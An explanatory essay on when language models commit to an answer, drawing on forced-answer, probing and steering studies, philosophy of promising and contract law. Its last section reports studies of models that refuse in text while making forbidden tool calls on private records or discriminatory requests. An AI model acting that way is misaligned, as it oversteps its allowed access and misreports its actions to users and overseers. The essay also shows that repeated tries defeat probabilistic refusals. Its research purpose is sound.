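- the favoured answer does not change between t and the verdict.

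The lead is the number of tokens from the commitment time to the point where a program can read the answer. Suppose δ at the first six positions is 0.5, 2.4, −1.0, 1.2, 2.6 and 3.1, and "yes" is readable at the seventh. The second position doesn't count, although δ is above 2 there, because the favoured answer changes to "no" at the third. The model favours "yes" from the fourth position on, but δ is only 1.2 at that point. It rises above 2 at the fifth position, so the commitment time is 5 and the lead is 2.

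Zhang and colleagues ran four versions of the experiment and later repeated them, controlling the output format more strictly. The table shows averages in tokens.

| Question | Answer readable at | Lead | Lead in the stricter repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 43 | 17 | 3.5 |
| The same, with a reworded prompt | 54 | 20 | 4.7 |
| The same, answered "affirmative" or "negative" | 41 | 17 | 4.2 |
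| Is one sum larger than another? | 37 | 31 | 13.7 |

The lead of 17 to 31 tokens is therefore not a fixed property of the model. A few long leads also raise the average on the three versions of the even-sum question, where the median is only 9 or 10 tokens. The template may explain some of the shorter leads, because the line just before the verdict gives the total as "even" or "odd". That line reveals the answer, but the program that looks for the verdict does not count it.

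The measure shows which answer the model is going to give, whether or not that answer is correct. When comparing two sums, the model answered wrongly about 16 per cent of the time. In most of those cases, it had already met the definition of commitment to the wrong answer, on average 19 tokens before giving it.

The commitment time can also be determined only afterwards, because the third condition depends on what happens next. Zhang and colleagues tried to detect it live with a simple rule, which counted a commitment as made once δ had passed 2 in either direction and its sign had held for three positions. On the even-sum questions, the rule predicted the verdict only 51 or 52 per cent of the time, little better than chance, because the favoured answer often changed later. In the stricter repeat, rules tuned to each kind of question were right 90 to 100 per cent of the time. The same problem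 arose with the woman who stopped comparing her job offers for one night, since nobody could tell that evening whether she would start again.

δ measures how strongly the model favours one verdict over the other, assuming it must give one, and not how close it is to answering. In the middle of the second line, the model is about to write a sum, so the chance that it would write a verdict there may be tiny. If that chance is one in a million for yes and one in ten million for no, δ is 2.3. The position can count as committed if this preference for yes has stabilised, even though the model would almost certainly write neither verdict.

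Zhang and colleagues also tried to steer the model's preference towards one answer by adding a set of numbers to the model's activations. At the strongest setting they tested, δ moved in the intended direction at 68 per cent of positions, but only by 0.12 on average, while the typical distance to the point where the preferred answer would change was about 2.6. The preferred answer changed at fewer than 2 per cent of positions, and in a small test of complete replies none of the final answers changed. The results so far show that δ predicts the answer but do not establish that it controls it, although a stronger or better-placed intervention might work.

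### What a model would say if stopped

A forced answer shows the answer a model would give if stopped at that point. The model might have ended with a different answer, or had none until the experimenter demanded one. The guessing games raised the same problem, since the secret number may not have existed until someone asked for it. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that demanding an answer may make a model commit when it would otherwise have kept deliberating. The same can happen to people when an experimenter makes them respond before their accumulated evidence reaches the bound in the drift diffusion model.

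An alternative is to let the model finish from the point where the text was cut, using random sampling. Zhang and colleagues point out that at temperature 0 the model would reproduce the rest of the text exactly and so reach the same answer from every point in the chain, which would show nothing about when the answer stopped changing.

*The Detection-Extraction Gap* (Wang and Zhu, 2026) compares the answers models give when forced to answer partway through their reasoning with those they reach when allowed to continue. Wang and Zhu cut chains of thought at nine points, from 10 to 90 per cent of their length. At each point they forced one answer and sampled eight free continuations. After a tenth of the chain, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode gave a correct forced answer on only 34 per cent of mathematics problems, but at least six of its eight continuations were correct on 70 per cent. The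 gap was wider for GPT-OSS 120B, at 22 per cent against 92. For Qwen3-32B, it had almost closed by 70 per cent of the way through the chain.

One problem is to evaluate 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which equals −50. After a tenth of the reasoning, all eight free continuations ended with −50, but the forced answer was 50, and it kept the wrong sign until 80 per cent of the chain was complete. The decision would therefore be dated near the end of the chain using forced answers, but near the beginning using free continuations.

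Wang and Zhu describe such models as knowing the answer before they can say it. The results can be explained more simply if each continuation works out the rest of the solution. Before a student who is good at sums starts this problem, we can predict that she will get −50, but she has not reached that answer yet. Qwen3-32B solves 82 per cent of these problems from scratch, so its success rate after a tenth of the chain is about what we would expect if that tenth had contributed nothing. Wang and Zhu's measurements begin at 10 per cent of the chain, so they cannot rule this out. Their formal definition of commitment is more cautious than their title, since it covers only how often continuations succeed, not the model's internal state.

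Each method therefore tests half of the evidence criterion, which is whether further reasoning would change the choice. Forcing an answer reveals the model's choice, if it has one, but cuts off the reasoning that might have changed it. Free continuations let the model keep reasoning, but they don't show whether it had already made a choice when they began. A stricter test would count an answer as settled only when nearly all of the free continuations end in the same answer as the forced one. By that test, the model had not settled on −50 after a tenth of its reasoning, although the outcome was already predictable.

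A predictable outcome may become less predictable as the model keeps reasoning. On the mathematics problems, the share of Qwen3-32B's continuations that reached the correct answer fell from 81 per cent halfway through the chain to 68 per cent near the end. Wang and Zhu attribute this drop to later reasoning that disturbs an answer the model could already have reached. For those problems, the halfway point would have been too early to treat the answer as settled.

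### Checks that could have changed the answer

A model's reasoning may still matter after its forced answer stops changing. Suppose a doctor suspects flu, orders a test, and the test confirms it. She would have said "flu" both before and after the result, but a different result would have changed her diagnosis. Lanham and colleagues say that such reasoning comes after the conclusion was already inevitable, but a stable answer is not enough to show that.

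To find out whether reasoning is like the doctor's test, one has to change the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues did this in a second experiment. In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a television, and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2 per cent. The researchers then changed the second figure to 20 per cent partway through the reasoning and let the model continue. It then got 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent.

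On all eight tests, inserting a mistake into the reasoning changed the answer more than cutting the reasoning short at a comparable point. On the easiest science questions, for example, the paper's index of how much the answer changed was 0.02 for cutting and 0.07 for mistakes, where 0 means the answer never changed. So some of the reasoning could have changed the answer even though it didn't. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of mistakes, because the model also wrote new text after each one, and randomness in that text can change an answer by itself.

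Larger models relied less on their reasoning on most of the tasks that Lanham and colleagues studied. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), which applied the same measure to three families of open models, suggests this may be because larger models' parameters already contain the information that the reasoning would supply. A model that can answer an easy question without reasoning will give the same answer wherever its reasoning is cut off, which is little evidence of how it would reason through a hard question.

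Some later evidence suggests that much of the reasoning text does nothing for the answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine open models on seven sets of problems. They estimated from each model's activations whether it had settled on the correct answer, and compared this with whether the answer had appeared in the text. The two agreed on about 62 per cent of steps. Of the mismatches they detected, 58 per cent came at steps where the internal signal had already stabilised and the model went on writing. When they replaced the text of such steps, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

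However, replacing a step mostly tests what happens when a check is missing. The doctor would still diagnose flu if her test result were lost, but not if it pointed to something else. Li and colleagues' finding shows that the models did not need these steps to keep their answers, but not that the steps could never have overturned one. *TERMINATOR* (2026), a paper on stopping models' reasoning early, notes that on harder problems a model may need to keep reasoning after its answer first appears to correct itself.

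The order still matters to anyone who reads a chain of thought to learn why a model answered as it did. The woman made her decision two days before she learned her sister's address, so the address could not explain it. Likewise, if a calculation appears in the text only after the answer is stable, writing it out cannot have first led the model to that answer, though it may have helped keep the answer stable. The comparison is imperfect because the woman learned the address after she decided, whereas a model has read the whole question before it writes its first sentence. The model may have used the same consideration in its activations from the beginning and put it into words only later.

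### Small models and checkable answers

Most of these findings come from open models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. The main exceptions are GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion) and Lanham and colleagues' model. To force an answer, a researcher has to see the chain of thought, cut it short and insert her own text. Outsiders can't do this when a developer hides or encrypts a commercial model's reasoning, so it isn't known whether the most capable models of 2026 behave the same way.

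The questions also have answers that a program can compare, such as a letter, a number or the name of a tool. Even for search queries, Datta and colleagues had to choose how similar two queries must be to count as the same. Scalena and colleagues warn that when a model uses tools or works on a long task, there may be no single final answer, and perhaps no commitment boundary. If the woman asked a model which job to take, its forced answer after two sentences might be the first job, while its finished reply might advise her to ask both firms for another week. A method that only counts switches between the two jobs could not classify that reply.

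## Reading a language model's choice from its internal activity

Forcing an answer interrupts the reasoning it is supposed to measure. Researchers who can record a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, can instead let it finish undisturbed and then check whether its earlier activations predict what it did, much as Soon and colleagues tried to predict from brain scans which button a person would press. The researchers make this prediction with a probe, a small classifier that they train separately from the model.

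### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know how early a model settles on calling a tool. She gives it a thousand requests and records its activations at one position in the text, such as the last token before the reasoning starts, and at one layer, which is one of the stages of the model's computation. She then lets the model finish, and labels each request 1 if the model called a tool and 0 if it didn't. The simplest probes compute

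p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)))

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the recorded activations, often several thousand of them, and p is the estimated probability of a tool call. Training adjusts the weights w₁, w₂ and so on until p is high for requests labelled 1 and low for the others. A probe with thousands of weights can fit its training examples by memorising them, so only its results on new requests count.

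Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly picked request that led to a tool call has a higher p than a randomly picked request that didn't. Suppose p is 0.9 and 0.4 for two requests that led to calls, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three that didn't. The request that led to a call has the higher p in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Plain accuracy can mislead when one outcome is rare. If a model acts in 13 per cent of cases, a probe that always predicts inaction is right 87 per cent of the time, but its AUROC is 0.5.

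A high AUROC shows that the choice is predictable from the activations, but the model may not represent the choice itself, because the activations may contain only the facts it will depend on. Similarly, an observer could predict that Mele's Ed would retaliate before Ed had decided to. Even if the model does represent the choice, that representation may not control what the model does.

### Tool calls before any reasoning

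In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Both models received requests from two collections, When2Call and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Each request came with a description of the available tools, and the model could call one or respond in another way, such as answering directly or asking for missing details.

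Just before the first token of reasoning, the AUROC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations and above 0.9 in the other. It dropped sharply about 5 per cent of the way through the reasoning, then climbed to nearly 1 by the end. Predictions made before the reasoning agreed with those made at the end on more than 80 per cent of requests, and the late predictions almost perfectly matched what the model did. The early probe was therefore usually right, but the model did the opposite of the probe's prediction on as many as one request in five.

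The dip might mean that the model becomes less settled when it starts to reason, or it might come from the probe. Boppana and colleagues found that ordinary probes, which use the activations at a single token, did little better than chance at predicting a model's answer from arbitrary points in long reasoning. They succeeded with a probe that combines activations from all the tokens so far and learns which to weight most heavily. The choice may therefore still have been present during the dip, in the activations at tokens that Esakkiraja and colleagues' probes did not use.

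### What the prompt gives away

Some of these choices are easy to predict without looking inside the model. If a user asks for the weather in Paris and the only tool is a weather service, the model will probably call it. Some When2Call requests come with no tools, so the model has nothing to call. A probe could score well just by detecting the empty tool list, which the activations would show whether or not the model had made a decision.

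Researchers train a second classifier on the words of the prompt alone to find out how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the prompt. If this text baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence of a decision. The main results in *Therefore I am. I Think* don't include this baseline, so they show that tool calls are predictable early, but not how much of the prediction comes from the request.

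*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) did include one. Its model, Qwen3-8B, read part of a conversation between several people and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. The table shows the AUROC for predicting the model's decision.

| What the classifier used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words of the conversation only | 0.631 |
| Activations before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| Activations after the reasoning | 0.976 |

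The first two figures differ by less than the uncertainty in either. Mendi and Bent also probed the model a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through its reasoning. The AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at those points and rose only at the end. This suggests that the model usually made its choice late, though the finding is based on 196 examples and only four positions within the reasoning.

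They then probed a version of the model they had fine-tuned to give its decision immediately, without reasoning. At the same position in the prompt, the probe's AUROC was 0.997, against 0.621 for the text baseline. The method can therefore find a decision in the activations when the model is about to give one, which makes the low figure for the reasoning model more informative. However, the fine-tuning also changed the model, so the difference between the two versions may not be due to reasoning alone.

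Before the model began reasoning, a probe could identify which of five kinds of help the conversation called for, such as correcting a factual error or defining a term. It was right about 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. By the end of the reasoning, its accuracy had fallen to 34 per cent. The model seems to have represented the kind of situation it was in before it settled what to do.

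Two things limit the result. The main test used three-line extracts, and on complete conversations Mendi and Bent found only a modest early signal beyond the text baseline. Their baseline also only counts words, giving more weight to rarer ones, so a probe could beat it without detecting a decision. A second language model given the same prompt might predict the first one's choice quite well from the meaning of the request. Beating a word count shows that the activations contain more than the prompt's vocabulary, but the extra information could be about the request's meaning rather than a decision.

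The two studies are compatible because their tasks differ in difficulty. Choosing whether to call a tool is often easy, and Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's choice of tool hardly ever changed as it reasoned. Qwen3-8B was poor at knowing when to interrupt a conversation, which is hard.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana and colleagues found that question difficulty matters in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They measured its effect by comparing the probe with a monitor, a second language model that read the reasoning so far and named the answer the reasoning had reached, if any. On MMLU, the easier set of questions, the probe was much more accurate than the monitor at first. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both started near chance and improved together.

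They summarised the difference by comparing how fast the two accuracies rose, with 0 meaning that the text reveals the answer as fast as the probe picks it up. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones, while GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227. Even on the harder science questions, then, some of GPT-OSS's written reasoning revealed the answer later than its activations did. Among DeepSeek models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, the final answer to an easy question was generally more predictable at the start of the reasoning in larger models.

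Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, but the probe gave the same option a probability of more than 90 per cent throughout. In another reply, to a question about what a line of code would print in Python 3, the model first reasoned from the rules of Python 2, and the probability the probe gave to the answer those rules imply rose to 90 per cent. At the 38th step the model turned to how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

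The Python question shows that a probe can predict an answer with high confidence before the model has decided. Further reasoning overturned the answer after the probe had put it at 90 per cent, so by the evidence criterion the model was still undecided at that point, even though it leaned strongly towards that answer.

The detailed counts also weaken the claim that backtracking and sudden realisations occur almost exclusively where the probe detects a large shift. In some of DeepSeek-R1's answers to the easier questions, the probe stayed at least 90 per cent confident throughout, yet 2 per cent of steps still contained a reconsideration, realisation or backtrack, compared with 4.5 per cent of steps in the other answers.

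In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found a similar pattern in five smaller models that had no special training in reasoning. These are their results for one of them, Gemma 2 9B, with the probe applied just before the model began to reason.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a statement contain an anachronism? | 87% | 88% | 0.999 |
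| Is some behaviour socially acceptable? | 90% | 89% | 0.996 |
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 78% | 89% | 0.956 |
| Does a conclusion follow logically? | 65% | 90% | 0.878 |

The answer was least predictable on the logic task, where reasoning helped most. That makes sense if the model had to write out the steps to get an answer at all.

Cox and colleagues doubt that the probes detect anything as specific as "my answer is A". When they translated what a probe had learned into words, they tended to get general concepts, such as "impossible" on the anachronism task. A model that represents a statement as impossible will normally go on to say that it contains an anachronism, but it may not yet have settled on that answer. Similarly, Monday's diary entry, "the first job is better", recorded a judgement about the job rather than a decision to take it.

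### The decision or the next word

A probe that predicts the final answer partway through the reasoning may instead be detecting which option the model is about to name. A model that compares several options has to name them, and just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. If that name is also the final answer, a probe trained to find the answer will succeed whether or not the model has settled on it.

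Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the candidate a model is about to name from its final answer by looking at moments when the next name was wrong. They gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial puzzles with several candidate answers and kept the runs in which it reached the correct one. In 353 of these runs, it mentioned a wrong candidate before naming the right one. They trained two probes of the same design on the activations at the token just before that mention, one to predict the candidate about to appear and the other to predict the final answer.

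The first probe was right about the next name 96.6 per cent of the time, where chance was 23.4 per cent. The second was right about the answer 22.1 per cent of the time, where chance was 18.6 per cent. Chance is higher for the next name because it can't be the correct answer, so there is one fewer candidate. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results, with 86.7 per cent for the next name and 24 per cent for the answer.

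Han and colleagues also tested whether the probe could identify the final answer shortly before the model first wrote it in its conclusion. Sixteen tokens before, the probe was right 18 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give. Its accuracy rose to 39 per cent at four tokens before and 86 per cent at one token before. A researcher who tested only that last position would have found strong evidence of a decision, although the model may just have been about to write the word.

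The probe may have failed to find the final answer because it was too weak. To check, Han and colleagues added a signal for the correct answer to the activations. With the signal at a tenth of full strength, the probe's success rate rose from 22 to 32 per cent. The probe could therefore detect a fairly faint signal of that form, but the model may encode its answer in a different form that the probe would miss.

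This confound affects some of the earlier figures more than others. Mendi and Bent's fine-tuned model was about to write its decision when they probed it, so an AUROC of 0.997 is unsurprising. By the end of a chain of thought, the text may already state the choice, and the decision comes next, so high scores there are weak evidence of when the model settled it. Probes applied before the reasoning are less affected, because the next word only begins the reasoning.

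Han and colleagues found the reverse in a second setting, where Qwen3-8B reasoned at length about multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Like Boppana and colleagues, they used probes that combined information from all the earlier tokens. At points where the next option the model would mention was not its final answer, the probe for the final answer beat a simple baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option beat its own baseline by 23. The final-answer probe was well above its baseline even before the model had mentioned any option by letter.

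On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe for the final answer picked the model's answer 80 per cent of the time and the correct answer 12 per cent. The probe was evidently tracking what the model would say rather than what was true. This is some of the best evidence that a model can represent its choice well before stating it, although the wrong answer could also be predictable from the text of a misleading question.

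Han and colleagues can't say why the order reversed, since the model, task, positions and probe all changed together, and their attempt at a matched comparison failed because some probes didn't train properly. A plausible reason is the kind of question. The artificial puzzles require step-by-step work, and Llama 3.1 8B did no better than chance when it had to answer them directly. A model can often recall the answer to an MMLU question, so an early probe has more to detect.

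### Changing the activations to change the choice

To test whether a representation controls the act, researchers alter it and see whether the model behaves differently. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the average activations before reasoning on requests that led to a tool call, μ₊, and on requests that didn't, μ₋. The difference between them gives a direction, v = μ₊ − μ₋. They then replaced the model's activations h with

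h′ = h + αv

where a positive α pushes towards a tool call and a negative one away from it. This is known as steering. The table shows how many of 100 choices flipped in each condition at the strongest setting.

| Model and collection | From calling to not calling | From not calling to calling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
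| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

A push of this size might disrupt a model whatever its direction. As a control, the researchers used a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task with activations of similar size, and it flipped none of the choices. However, when Cox and colleagues steered their smaller models in random directions, many answers changed, in some cases about half, as would happen if the model were guessing. Steering along the probe's direction still changed more answers than steering in random directions.

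The reasoning often adapted to the flipped choice. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music, but with steering it reasoned that the user must want the volume control because that was the available function, and it set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the changes in reasoning. They agreed on 58 of the When2Call requests where steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool, and in 53 of those they found invented facts or intentions. People who missed the swap in the choice-blindness experiments similarly explained a choice that someone else had arranged.

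The flips show that this direction can influence tool calls, but not that the state before the reasoning determined them, because Esakkiraja and colleagues kept adding the vector while the model wrote its reasoning and its final action. If the woman's brother argued for the rival job every day until she signed for it on Friday, his success would not prove that she had decided on Monday. A better test would steer the model only before it starts to reason.

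The pushes were also strong. The formula defines α = 1 as a push that moves a typical "no call" state to a typical "call" state. For Qwen3-4B, α went up to 12, and α = 4 flipped between 6 and 16 per cent of choices. If the early state fixed the choice, one might expect a much smaller push to be enough, although the model may hold the same information in layers the steering didn't reach.

Cox and colleagues also steered the model throughout its reasoning and answer, and they acknowledge that this may partly have made one answer word more likely. Some of their results suggest a wider effect. For example, a steered model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player and drew the matching conclusion, so the steering had changed its reasoning as well. In other cases, the model stated true premises and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them, as one would expect if the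 steering had acted on the answer alone. When they tried the method on a model trained to reason, few answers changed.

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports a more precise intervention on a single feature (one component of the model's internal activity) that makes the token that opens a tool call more likely. The experiment used prompts on which the model would normally analyse a request instead of acting. Replacing the feature's value with its value from matched prompts where the model acts led to tool calls in 37 per cent of cases, compared with 6.5 per cent for a control feature. This is good evidence that the feature controls the start of the call, but it may only carry out a choice that other parts of the model made earlier.

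Such control can be narrow. In an exploratory test using their puzzles, Han and colleagues replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. The model then wrote the second name 70 per cent of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent when they changed nothing. The swapped activations controlled the next name but apparently not the decision.

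### When written reasoning overrides an early choice

If an early representation completely controlled the act, changing the text written afterwards would make no difference. Lin, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), using models that take in camera images, write out their reasoning and then issue a command to a vehicle or robot. They replaced the model's reasoning with an incorrect version and left the images unchanged. On a navigation task, the model's F1 score, which combines the share of its commands that are right with the share of required commands it gives, fell from 72 to 12 per cent. These models had learned to base their actions on the reasoning they wrote first, so the effect may be larger than it would be in a chatbot.

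The effect in *Why2Speak* was smaller. When Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning off halfway, 28 per cent of the decisions to speak or stay silent changed. When they replaced all of the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length, 40 per cent changed. Much of this effect comes from disrupting the format, since the model speaks almost every time without its reasoning. But some decisions that changed with the filler stayed the same when the model kept the first half of its real reasoning, so the content of the reasoning also mattered.

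*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* combines the two kinds of evidence in its anachronism task. In all five models, a probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began, with an AUROC of at least 0.988. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed no more than a fifth of the answers. But when Cox and colleagues inserted reasoning with a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, more than half of the answers changed in every model. By the evidence criterion, those answers were still open to change by inserted reasoning, although few of them seem to have depended on the reasoning the models wrote themselves.

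## Refusals and promises compared with what is then done

Researchers use probes to look for a choice before the model announces one. Under the declaration criterion, a decision counts as made when it is announced, provided the announcement binds the speaker, as the woman's signature did on Friday.

### Promising as an act

The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that people often use a sentence to do something rather than to describe something. Someone who says "I promise to be there" has promised by saying it. Austin called such utterances performatives. They are neither true nor false, but they can go wrong. If a passer-by with no authority to name a ship smashes a bottle against it and announces a name, the act misfires and the ship remains unnamed. If a man promises to come with no intention of coming, he abuses the practice of promising, but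 he has still promised.

In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle explained why an insincere promise still counts as a promise. Someone who promises takes on an obligation and presents himself as intending to meet it, whether or not he does, and other people can hold him to that. If a promise required a real intention, a liar could get out of it by proving that he never meant to keep it.

Contract law follows a similar rule. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), W. O. Lucy and A. H. Zehmer were drinking in a Virginia restaurant when Lucy offered Zehmer $50,000 for his farm. Zehmer wrote out an agreement to sell on the back of a restaurant bill, and he and his wife signed it. He later said that he had been joking and had only wanted Lucy to admit that he didn't have the money. Lucy had taken him seriously and started raising the money the next day. Virginia's highest court ordered the sale to go through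 because Zehmer's words and actions would have led a reasonable person to think that he meant to sell. A secret intention makes no difference unless the other side knows about it.

If Zehmer was telling the truth, he never decided to sell his farm under the intention criterion, but under the declaration criterion he decided when he signed. It seems more accurate to say that he acquired an obligation without deciding to. The declaration criterion also excludes decisions that people keep to themselves, such as the one the woman made on Tuesday night.

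Treating a decision as made only when it is announced works better for people who decide in an official role. A judge may make up her mind on Monday, but she hasn't decided the case until she gives her ruling on Friday, and if she dies on Wednesday, the case is still undecided.

### Three uses of "I won't"

Like "I'm taking the job", the words "I won't take it" can report a decision, make a prediction or give a promise. As a report, they are false if the woman is still undecided, even if she never takes the second job. As a prediction, they are wrong only if she later takes it. If she is making a promise, perhaps to a friend who wants the job herself, she takes on an obligation to turn it down, and she can keep or break that promise whatever she had decided when she spoke.

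A model's "I won't help with that" could be, among other things, a report of a decision or a prediction. As a report, it is accurate only if the model had already decided not to help, which probes can sometimes suggest. As a prediction, it is accurate if the model then doesn't help.

The third use, promising, fits a model least well. Promising works among people because the speaker can be reproached, sued or distrusted afterwards. A model that refuses today may have no record of the refusal tomorrow and has nothing to lose. The company that runs the model can accept an obligation, but then its own promise binds it, whatever the model writes. The wording "I can't help with that" is also confusing, because the model can often produce the requested text and the sentence expresses a policy.

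### A refusal as one draw

Because of sampling, a model may refuse a request one time and comply with it the next. If a model refuses a request with probability 0.9 and ten people send it independently, the chance that all ten get a refusal is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35. There is therefore a 65 per cent chance that the model complies at least once. In general, for a probability of refusal r and n independent tries,

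P(at least one compliance) = 1 − rⁿ

| Probability of refusing | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The formula assumes that every try has the same probability and that the tries don't affect each other. At temperature 0, repeating a request should not change the response. A published refusal rate of 90 per cent may also mean that the model always refuses nine out of ten different requests and never refuses the tenth, in which case repeating any one of them would not change whether the model refuses it.

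Researchers have to send each request many times to tell these cases apart, but most of the studies below sent each one only once or a few times. A model that refuses with probability 0.7 will still refuse three times in a row about a third of the time, so three refusals are weak evidence of how firm the model is. A few trials per request are enough to estimate an average refusal rate over many requests, but not to show that a model is settled on refusing a particular one.

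### The preferred answer and the drawn answer

Sampling can also produce an answer that the model ranked lower than another. Shkolnikov calls it "selection misattribution" to treat such an answer as the one the model preferred. He showed two models records such as an equipment log with seven warnings, and asked whether there were more than five. Before sampling an answer, he measured which one each model favoured.

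The models sometimes gave the false answer even though they gave the true one a higher probability. Many programs that run models discard improbable tokens before drawing one at random. This left the false answer available in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma 4 26B and 31 of 480 for Qwen 3.6 27B, and about one in five answers drawn in those cases was false. The program's settings therefore partly determine whether a model seems to lie.

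The error Shkolnikov defines for false reports can also occur with refusals. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to refusing to delete a file and 0.1 to deleting it, and the program draws the deletion. Someone who reads the record and concludes that the model wanted to delete the file has made this error. Someone who sees a refusal in the record of another run and concludes that the model would never delete the file has made a similar one.

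Once software carries out the tool call, however, the file is gone, despite the model's preference for refusing. The sampled output is the choice that takes effect in that run. It usually also determines what comes next, as a sampled number did in the guessing games once it was in the text. The preference still better predicts what the model will do in the next run.

For a short time after the program draws a word, that word may not yet commit the model to anything. If the program draws "Sure" and the model then writes "but I can't do that", the "Sure" did not determine what the model did. A tool call leaves less room for correction because the software acts on it, much as the court enforced what Zehmer had signed. The court would have excused Zehmer if Lucy had known he was joking, but software makes no such exception unless a developer builds in a check.

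One could also treat the whole system as the agent, including the program that draws the tokens. That agent deletes the file one time in ten and has no hidden preference for refusing. Its developer could have set it up differently. On this view, selection misattribution is an error about the model but not about the product people use, and a person who has lost a file may reasonably care only about the product.

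### Four explanations for a mismatch

At least four explanations are possible when an agent says one thing and does another. Suppose the woman says on Wednesday that she won't take the second job, then signs for it on Friday.

| Explanation | In the woman's case | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No decision had been made | She was still undecided on Wednesday | Before the statement, the choice varies from run to run or with small changes of wording |
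| The decision was made and later dropped | A phone call on Thursday changed her mind | The choice is stable, then changes after new information or reasoning |
| The decision was lost | She forgot what she had settled | The record is missing when the agent acts, and restoring it changes the act |
| The statement was false when made | She already meant to take the second job | A contrary plan exists, or the agent already lacks the means to do what it says |

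The explanations can overlap. A woman who says "I've decided against it" while she is still undecided has also made a false statement, though she isn't hiding a plan. With models, researchers can test some of these explanations directly by rerunning the same text or by removing and restoring parts of it.

### Refusing in text and calling the tool

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) looked for runs in which a model both refused and made a forbidden tool call. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools in six regulated fields such as medicine and finance. Most of the 17,420 runs contained an improper request, such as one for patients' records. They used fixed rules to identify forbidden calls and searched for refusal phrases to identify refusals.

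All six models sometimes refused in text and made a forbidden tool call in the same run. This happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs even when the instructions told the models to check that each action was authorised. When the instructions instead encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79 per cent), compared with 7 per cent for Claude.

These figures may not show broken refusals, because Cartagena and Teixeira judged the refusal on the model's last message, after its tool calls had finished. A model might fetch a patient's file, see what it contains and then refuse to pass it on. They also counted a run as a mismatch only if no planted personal data appeared in the model's text. In such a run, the refusal "I can't share these records" was accurate about the reply, although the model should not have opened the records.

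They argue that this is hard to believe of the 167 cases with a single forbidden call, because the model made one call and stopped. But a model that looked once and then declined would produce the same pattern. In their tests, most calls to a tool that retrieved sensitive data counted as forbidden, whatever the model did with the result. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) finds the same order in open models, which issued the call and then declined in words. In many of these runs, then, the model most likely had not decided against the request when it made the call, or it changed its decision afterwards.

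A more troubling case would be a model that writes "I won't" and then makes the tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira did not score refusals in messages that also contained tool calls, so their figures don't show how often this happens. The other studies described here don't provide a sound estimate either, because they judge the final text or compare separate conversations.

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on 108 plainly unethical workplace requests, such as filtering job applicants by sex, and varied the language and the instructions over 194,400 trials. The models made a tool call with real content in 16,822 trials. Another model, acting as judge, found that in 8.57 per cent of these, the tested model made a harmful call and also refused or raised an ethical objection.

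That is less than 1 per cent of all trials, and a different measure from Cartagena and Teixeira's. Bonás and colleagues measured the share of calls that came with a refusal, while the 79 per cent for GPT-5.2 is the share of refusals that came with a call. The rate also varied greatly between models. Llama 4 Scout had 137 mismatches in 272 calls, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no such calls, so they had no rate.

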